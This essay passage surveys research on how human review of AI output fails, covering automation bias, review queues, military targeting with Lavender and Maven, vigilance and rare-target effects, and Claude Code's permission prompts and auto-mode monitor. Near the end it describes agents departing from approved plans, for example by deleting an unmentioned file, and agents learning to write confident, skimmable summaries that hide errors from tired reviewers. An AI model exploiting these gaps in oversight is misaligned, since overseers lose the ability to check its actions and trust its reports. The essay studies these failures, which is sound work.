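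Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of treating one group more often, at least at first, but a weaker defence of the final ratings, because by then the physicians had seen 60 outcomes and only had to judge how well the drug had worked.

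### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This lets them see when the two answers differ, but the results are mixed.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

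Most of the advantage disappeared when participants saw the AI's wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 260 participants reviewed nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. At the same step, 31.3% of those who had judged first gave the right answer in all three of those cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

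In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's answer, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's rating and the evidence, which shows that a reviewer can reject a wrong answer without reaching the right one.

Trainee teachers did better when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave them descriptions of classroom situations and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's 12 recommendations were deliberately misleading. In one, the AI treated a quiet student as uninterested, even though in the description the student took notes and finished the work.

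When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first chose both the right plan and the right reason in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Trainees who judged first copied the misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the advice was good, the groups did about equally well, so there was no clear sign that judging first made trainees less willing to accept good advice.

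These are the final results in each study when the AI was wrong:

| Study | Task | Right after judging first | Right after seeing the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, last ten recordings | Classify heart sounds | 52% | 65% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Judge guilt from statements | 43% | 34% (not significant) |
| Yan | Choose a teaching plan and reason | 54% | 37% |

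The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A trainee who doubted the AI could point to a sentence about the student's notes that showed why it was wrong. Replaying an ambiguous heart sound would give a physician no new evidence for judging the AI's answer.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the witness statements in the criminal cases were also clear. The way the last question was asked may also have mattered. Agudo's participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating, so they started from its answer, whereas Yan's participants chose a plan and reason again for themselves. No experiment here has compared the two ways of asking. An organisation could easily try the second, for example by giving reviewers a blank form instead of a "confirm" button.

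### When people and AI do better together

Kokje and colleagues tried a stricter version of judging first. People compared two faces and gave an answer, and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs, and people working with it this way were right on 93.2%. This is a very small gain, but it shows how the balance between corrected and introduced errors works:

| Per 100 pairs of faces | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
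|---|---|---|
| AI errors that people avoided | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Right AI answers that people got wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Change from the AI alone | −0.2 | +0.7 |

The gain came from people rejecting fewer right answers. When a wrong AI answer appeared after a disagreement, people kept their own correct answer 84% of the time. But if a person made the same mistake as the AI, no warning appeared and the mistake stood. As a result, people agreed with the AI's errors slightly more often than when they saw every AI answer from the start.

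Gains like this are not typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both, illustrate this:

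| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves over the AI. People who are right only 55% of the time about hotel reviews have little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

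The heart-sound study partly fits this pattern. On the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants working with it 81.5%, so involving them lowered accuracy. Once the AI began to fail, the participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they would have been without it. A human reviewer could therefore limit the harm from a broken tool and still do worse than a doctor who had no tool.

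Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. When people saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people saw both, the combination did better by 0.30, but this estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. These results compare different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

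Feedback also has to be informative. The physicians in Vinas's experiments saw an outcome for every patient, but one recovery is almost no evidence of whether that patient's label was right. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. A radiologist would probably learn more from seeing the confirmed diagnosis for each scan on which they and the bleeding detector had disagreed, because it would show directly which of them had been wrong.

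## When results arrive faster than people can check them

Checking a result against other evidence takes time. A radiologist has to open the scan, and a programmer has to read the changed code. If results come quickly enough, reviewers have to check each one less carefully, leave some unchecked, or let results wait.

### What operational speed means

Operational speed has two parts. The number of results a system produces per hour in real use determines how many reviewers an organisation needs, and the time before each result takes effect determines whether even an idle reviewer could act soon enough.

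A system can produce few results and still leave people little time to check each one. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles to the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov. Such alarms were very rare, but he had only minutes to judge this one. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* recounts how he correctly decided that the system had malfunctioned. An insurer's claims software, by contrast, may produce thousands of results an hour, but a bill can usually wait a few days.

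| | Few results per hour | Many results per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes before effect | Missile warning | Share trading |
| Days before effect | Planning an operation | Insurance claims |

One tool can also produce results with different deadlines. The bleeding detector reorders the queue immediately, but its diagnosis is held until a radiologist signs it.

### How a queue builds up

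Suppose a program raises 1,200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and each takes 90 seconds to review properly. That is 30 hours of work, but two reviewers have only 16 hours between them. They can either check every alert for 48 seconds each, or review 640 properly and leave 560 unchecked.

Four reviewers have 32 hours between them, which is enough to review the alerts. Alerts will still wait about five minutes on average, because they arrive in clusters, some reviews take much longer than others, and reviewers cannot save idle time for busy periods.

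| Reviewers | Alerts left at the end of the shift | Average wait | Alerts still unopened after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 560 | Grows all day | Nearly all |
| 3 | About 240 | Grows all day | Nearly all |
| 4 | Few | 5.2 minutes | 73% |
| 5 | Few | 33 seconds | 20% |
| 6 | Few | 9 seconds | 5% |

The figures for four or more reviewers come from a standard queueing formula, Erlang C. It assumes that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely (many short and a few very long), that each alert goes to the next free reviewer, and that nobody takes a break. The waits are long-run averages, so the average wait with four reviewers would be closer to four minutes in a shift that starts with no backlog. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the wait would be about half as long, and if the alerts also arrived exactly 24 seconds apart, there would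 be no wait.

The last column matters when results take effect automatically. If each alert concerned a payment that goes through after one minute, four reviewers would open only about a quarter of the alerts in time, even though they would eventually review almost all of them.

A team this close to its limit is also easy to overwhelm. Another 120 alerts would bring the work to 33 hours, and four reviewers would fall behind. Someone who wanted a particular alert to go unread could try to trigger many harmless ones first.

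The team could also shorten the wait by hurrying. If four reviewers cut the average review from 90 seconds to 75, the average wait would fall from about five minutes to under one. A manager would see this improvement the same day, but might never find out what the reviewers missed as a result.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Reviewers sometimes hurry even when the results could wait. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had been rejecting claims in batches. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests Cigna accepted for it and flagged any mismatch, and a doctor signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx was a simple matching program, but the doctors who signed its denials were in much the same position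 as people who approve an AI tool's results.

It takes 100 hours to do 300,000 reviews at 1.2 seconds each, but at five minutes each it would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 80 doctors for two months. That is expensive, but an insurer could do it or send fewer claims to be denied.

Cigna denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system sped up payment for routine screenings. It later added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. This limits the harm, although a patient could still be left with the bill. Patients could appeal, but ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% to do so. If that was right, most wrong denials probably stood.

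### Automatic trading halts

Share-trading programs make thousands of trades in the time a person takes to read one, so extra reviewers would not help. Exchanges therefore have software respond first.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by two US regulators, high-frequency trading programs traded over 27,000 contracts in a popular stock-index future in 14 seconds, mostly with each other. People had no time to meet and discuss a response, but the exchange's software automatically paused trading in that future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

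In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The firm had no working automatic stop, and it lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but they did not act on them. Once trading had begun, one of their attempts to fix the problem made it worse. Staff were watching the system and had the power to stop it, but the losses grew faster than they could work out what was wrong.

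US exchanges now halt almost all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, unless the fall comes late in the trading day. This happened four times in March 2020. People choose the threshold beforehand and use the pause to find out what is happening, but they do not decide whether to pause.

Automatic halts can be false alarms too. The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds for 24 August 2015, and some of them made other funds harder to value. Exchanges can accept such mistakes because a halt usually only delays a trade, but they would be much harder to accept from a system that responds by firing a weapon.

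### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known report of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds approving a strike, although they knew Lavender misidentified people in about 10% of cases. Many checked only that the target was a man, so they would miss any man the system had wrongly marked as a militant.

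One officer, quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, described doing dozens of these reviews a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, sixty reviews take 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain why each one got so little time. The officer may have had many other duties, and The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes extreme pressure on operators to strike quickly.

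The Guardian's headline puts the number of people identified at 37,000. If a proper check took half an hour, checking all of them would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for 100 analysts. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That may have been true given the staff available and the pace commanders wanted, but both were partly choices.

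The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. An analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must then assess each strike individually before deciding whether to carry it out. No tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

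These are rules, and the statement gives no review times. An army could require all of these steps while its officers rushed through them, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. NZ Herald quotes a former military leader who said that such software compressed a week of work into 30 minutes. But +972's sources are anonymous, and as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, outsiders can't fully check their claims unless the IDF open their systems. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

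The 20-second figure applies to one stage of review during one period of the war. No comparable figure appears to be public for 2025 or 2026.

### The air campaign in Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence, marks possible targets and suggests weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times as many as was possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

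These numbers don't measure how long anyone spent on a target. Planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets well before the war, and could have spent weeks checking them.

The journalist Katrina Manson reports that the Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards (cited in GZERO Media, 2026). She says the ability to verify or cross-check targets is eroding as a result.

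Some of the extra speed may come without any loss of care. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project behind Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, each analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets and still think about each one for as long as before.

CSIS also cites an exercise in which a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, or about 100 times as many targets per person. Taken at face value, that ratio and Cukor's percentages would mean that the time for analysis fell to about a third. But Cukor's percentages were rough, and many of the 2,000 probably did other work, so the real change could be quite different.

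Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a video that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also said that AI could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds. A military spokesman, quoted in Jewish World Review's *war games*, said that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification. That would be a good use of AI if analysts spend the time they save doing so. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

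### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record after the site changed.

Sources still disagree about how far AI was responsible for the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data, which it calls a human error. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)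 reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. It also reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site.

All of these could be true at once. If a person approved the target after reading an outdated record, the approval was real, but that person could not have caught the mistake from the record. Someone needed to compare it with a recent image. Because buildings don't move, they could have done this before the war, when there was no rush.

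US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help if the software compares each record with new images, but a program that checks only the old record would repeat the error faster.

### The case for removing the human decision

Many military leaders see speed as an advantage in itself. An American general quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya said that "Shortening kill chains is universally good". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects official statements from several countries. Under its defence plan, Japan aims to use AI to speed up decisions by 2027, and an Australian paper predicts that opponents who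 adopt AI will decide dramatically faster.

According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, software can cut the time needed to observe and understand a situation to almost nothing, but the whole process still runs at human speed if a person then has to decide. The article argues that an opponent who removes the human decision will act first.

The article makes its strongest case about cyberattacks. It cites a tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If an attacker needs only hours, holding a repair until the next day for approval leaves enough time for an attack.

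The article also argues that there is little point in having the system if a reviewer repeats all of its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. Reviewers who approve everything are the worst option, since they slow the system down without making it safer.

The point about reviewers who approve everything is right, but the dilemma is too strict, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Maven may search more than 179 streams of data to propose a building, but an analyst checking whether that building is now a school may need only one recent photograph. The Cipher Brief's article itself accepts that reviewers catch obvious errors the software misses. It does not recommend full autonomy for lethal decisions, and it says armed forces should treat reversible actions differently from irreversible ones.

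### The case that haste is a choice

Critics of this view doubt that most decisions are so urgent. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that leaders confused speed and scale with military victory. Nearly nine months and well over 13,000 targets after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces. This is evidence against assuming that more strikes per day bring victory, though it does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

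The list of targets also suggests that many could have waited. The Arms Control Association's count includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, and a factory can usually be struck a day later. Speed is easier to justify for the 1,500 air defence targets in the count, because an air defence battery can move or shoot down an aircraft. Commanders might reply that waiting gives Iran time to empty even a factory once an attack has begun. That is a reason to check factories before the first strike rather than spend only 20 seconds on each.

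Petrov's case is often cited in favour of human judgment, and it shows that a person can be useful with only minutes to decide. However, it is a single success, and stories of officers who confirmed a false alarm in an exercise are rarely retold. It helped that Petrov could doubt the warning without having to act on it at once.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. They point out that the main US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets, on the assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact. In September 2026, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

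Their proposal would take a lot of time. If Maven produced 5,000 targets a day and each review took half an hour, one stage of review would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working eight hours each. But Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates it now has about 80,000. Most are probably not trained to review targets, but an organisation of that size could find 300 reviewers per stage if it made review a priority.

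### When review is impossible and when it is only expensive

When a result takes effect sooner than anyone could read it and respond, no one can review it first, and hiring more people does not change this. When each result could wait but there are many of them, review is possible but expensive, and more reviewers, fewer results or a deliberate delay can all help.

| Task | Time available | Review of each action beforehand |
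|---|---|---|
| Stop a runaway trading program | Seconds or less | Impossible |
| Shoot down an incoming rocket | Seconds to a few minutes | Often impossible |
| Block a cyberattack in progress | Seconds to hours | Sometimes impossible |
| Strike a missile launcher that may move | Minutes to hours | Possible if reviewers are ready |
| Strike a factory | Usually days or more | Expensive |
| Deny an insurance claim | Usually days | Expensive |

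The times are approximate, and the same task can move from one group to another. A security team may have no time to approve disconnecting an infected computer, but a day to decide whether to erase it. An organisation that says review is impossible should be able to name the harm an hour's delay would cause.

The time reviewers have also depends on what the system does when nobody answers. If unread insurance claims stay pending, a long queue inconveniences patients and the insurer. But it causes wrong denials if the program denies every claim that nobody has read within a minute, a limit the insurer chose and can change.

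When review is impossible, people can make decisions beforehand. Air defence officers can decide which areas a system may protect and what kinds of object it may fire at, and they can switch it off when friendly aircraft are nearby. They need to test those limits carefully, because nobody will have time to reconsider them once a rocket is in the air.

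## How repetition wears down attention

Reviewers who have enough time for every result may still miss things because the work is repetitive. Three effects can cause this, and people often confuse them. In vigilance decline, people notice fewer signals the longer they keep watch. In the rare-target effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, even early in a session. In approval fatigue, people scrutinise requests less as they approve one after another. These effects need different remedies. For example, a break can restore vigilance, but it does not make targets more common.

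### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that showed German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press), they were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

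In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test. Participants watched a 6-inch pointer that moved one step a second around a plain white surface. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or on about one move in 100, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for two hours without a break.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered fully. Another group had to listen for a telephone message while they watched, which made them worse overall. But they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. For a further group, learning in advance when to expect more signals made no difference.

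Later experiments found much the same pattern with many other tasks. According to National Academies Press, people also do worse when they have to inspect more events per minute, even if the share that are signals stays the same.

### Why people report fewer signals

People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at recognising them, have become more reluctant to report them, or have stopped looking. The number of missed signals does not show which has happened, but the number of false alarms can help distinguish these causes.

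Suppose a person gives each event a score for how much it looks like a signal. The scores for ordinary events follow a bell curve, and the scores for signals follow another one, two standard deviations higher. Someone who reports everything above the midpoint catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of ordinary events. Three different changes would each reduce the catch to 69%:

| What changes | Signals caught | False alarms |
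|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 16% |
| Signals look more ordinary, with scores half a standard deviation lower | 69% | 16% |
| The person requires a score half a standard deviation higher | 69% | 7% |
| The person ignores the display 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

National Academies Press reports that people have often become more cautious about reporting signals, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. A real loss of ability seems to occur mainly in very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows that it is still unclear whether caution or lost ability explains the decline in detection. Two of the earliest studies to separate these causes reached opposite conclusions, and according to the review, someone who stops looking for a while can appear both more cautious and less able.

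### Radiologists who did not get worse

These findings come mostly from laboratories. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The share of cancers the experts found did not change significantly as they read up to 200 women's images without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman, mostly because they recalled fewer healthy women. Their average reading time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds over the same span.

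In part of the study, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went. This suggests that the pattern did not arise because harder cases came first. Vigilance may still decline slightly in other settings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases, although it did not control for the order of cases.

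The difference from Mackworth's results probably has to do with timing. Mackworth's pointer kept moving whether or not anyone was looking, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader dismisses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and screening. The mammogram readers also set their own pace and chose when to rest.

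A reviewer on the loop, watching a live AI system, has a task much like Mackworth's. A reviewer in the loop, whose approval the system waits for, is closer to the mammogram readers and may be less prone to vigilance decline. But the system's waiting doesn't protect the reviewer from the rare-target effect.

### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017).

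Some of these misses may happen because people answer "no" before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment in which 2% of the pictures contained a tool. People missed 31% of the tools, but a second group, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed only 10%. Those who corrected a miss had seen the tool but had already answered "no", as they did on almost every picture.

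Kunar and colleagues note that in later experiments the effect remained even with a correction key. Eye-tracking showed that people often gave up before looking at the target. Even so, an undo option is easy to add. Software could wait a few seconds before acting on an approval, so that a reviewer who clicked too soon could take it back.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that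 the group had missed in the clinic.

The later session was obviously an experiment, so the two conditions differed in more than how common cancer was. Kunar and colleagues describe the clinical evidence as mixed because some studies found that rarity made no difference. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found the effect in airport screeners and in drivers looking for road hazards.

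This is consistent with the finding that mammogram readers performed equally well throughout a session. The rarity of cancer could have made them miss the same extra share of cases from start to finish.

Manipulation is likely to be much rarer than cancer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who is good at finding common faults could still be poor at finding tampering.

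The rare-target effect also suggests that radiologists would catch a smaller share of fakes when fakes are rare than they did in the earlier tests. They caught 45% of AI-generated chest X-rays in a test where 80% of the images were fake. If rarity reduced that rate by the same proportion as in Evans's study, they would catch about 36%.

Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Giving people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on their answers, was the only method that helped them find more of the rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms.

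An organisation could plant bad items to make them more common. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could not correct themselves missed 31% of targets when 2% of pictures contained one, and 19% when 10% did. Suppose 1,000 items include 20 bad ones. Planting 89 more would bring the share of bad items to 10%. If the same miss rates applied, reviewers would miss about four of the original 20 instead of six, but would have 9% more items to review.

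### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it needs the user's permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which another AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing auto mode with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving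 it did no harm.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including nearly all of those that people stopped. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but the low starting rate is more surprising. About 83% of testers approved the command even early on, before they had seen many prompts. If the 17% rate had held throughout, testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so fatigue that built up during the session explains only a small part of the failures. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the command.

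The testers may also have thought it didn't matter. They were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to protect. A programmer responsible for a real database might look more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

Each session contained only one planted danger. A tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts had good reason to expect another, so the fall could come partly from the rare-target effect. It could also reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest saw the most prompts. Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the command early and how many saw it late, or how it chose when to show it. Giving some testers a break after 40 prompts would help show whether tiredness caused the fall.

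Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Testing with a clearly dangerous command may also favor an automatic check designed to block such commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, auto mode missed 17%. The experiment did not compare false alarms either, so a check that blocked everything would have caught every danger. Auto mode does not block everything, and in the earlier test it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

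These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they probably do not account for a gap of 75 percentage points. Data from real use point the same way. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But an AI model graded the harm, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

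The result also provides little evidence about people who do check carefully. Anthropic wrote in its earlier account that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. It takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through the requests without reviewing them.

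Other explanations are possible. Plans are probably rarer than permission requests, so users may have more attention to give each one. Plans may also be easier to understand, since they can describe the work in ordinary language, while a command's effect may depend on a single symbol in a line of code.

Plans may need changing more often than commands do. A user who wanted a small repair may get a plan to rewrite half the program, and rejecting the plan is a normal way to ask for another. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

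This last explanation could account for the whole difference. Suppose users are equally careful with plans and commands, rejecting 80% of bad items and 2% of good ones. If 47% of plans and 1.3% of commands were bad, users would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue.

The planted command is better evidence because every tester should have rejected it. Only 13.6% did, so the assumption that users catch 80% of bad commands looks far too optimistic. Frequency or readability therefore probably matters as well. Researchers could test this by planting known flaws in both plans and commands and varying how often each appears.

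Users' settings show more directly that they dislike the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, and while they are off, users have no prompts to review.

Careful review of plans may not make up for this. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent can depart from a good plan, for example by deleting a file the plan didn't mention.

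### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

Repetition may also do harm that outlasts a session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave the work to an agent stop practising the skills they need to check it.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the original argument about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Automating a plant leaves its operators to watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge saw several problems with this:

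- Manual skill fades without practice. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, but one who is out of practice may overshoot in both directions, and may not be able to tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault.
- People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it.
- Operators need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for this.
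- Something is usually wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's research as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The loss of skill might not appear for years. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. A software team could face the same problem. Its senior programmers may be able to review an agent's code because they spent years writing their own, but new programmers who have only approved code may not learn to recognise bad code.

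### Do AI agents make reviewers worse?

Mitchell and colleagues think agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. Users respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passed its tests. They then do less of the thinking that keeps them able to judge the work.

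Their paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, agents may learn to write more of them, even if nobody intends this. Those summaries make errors harder to notice, which leads to more careless approvals.

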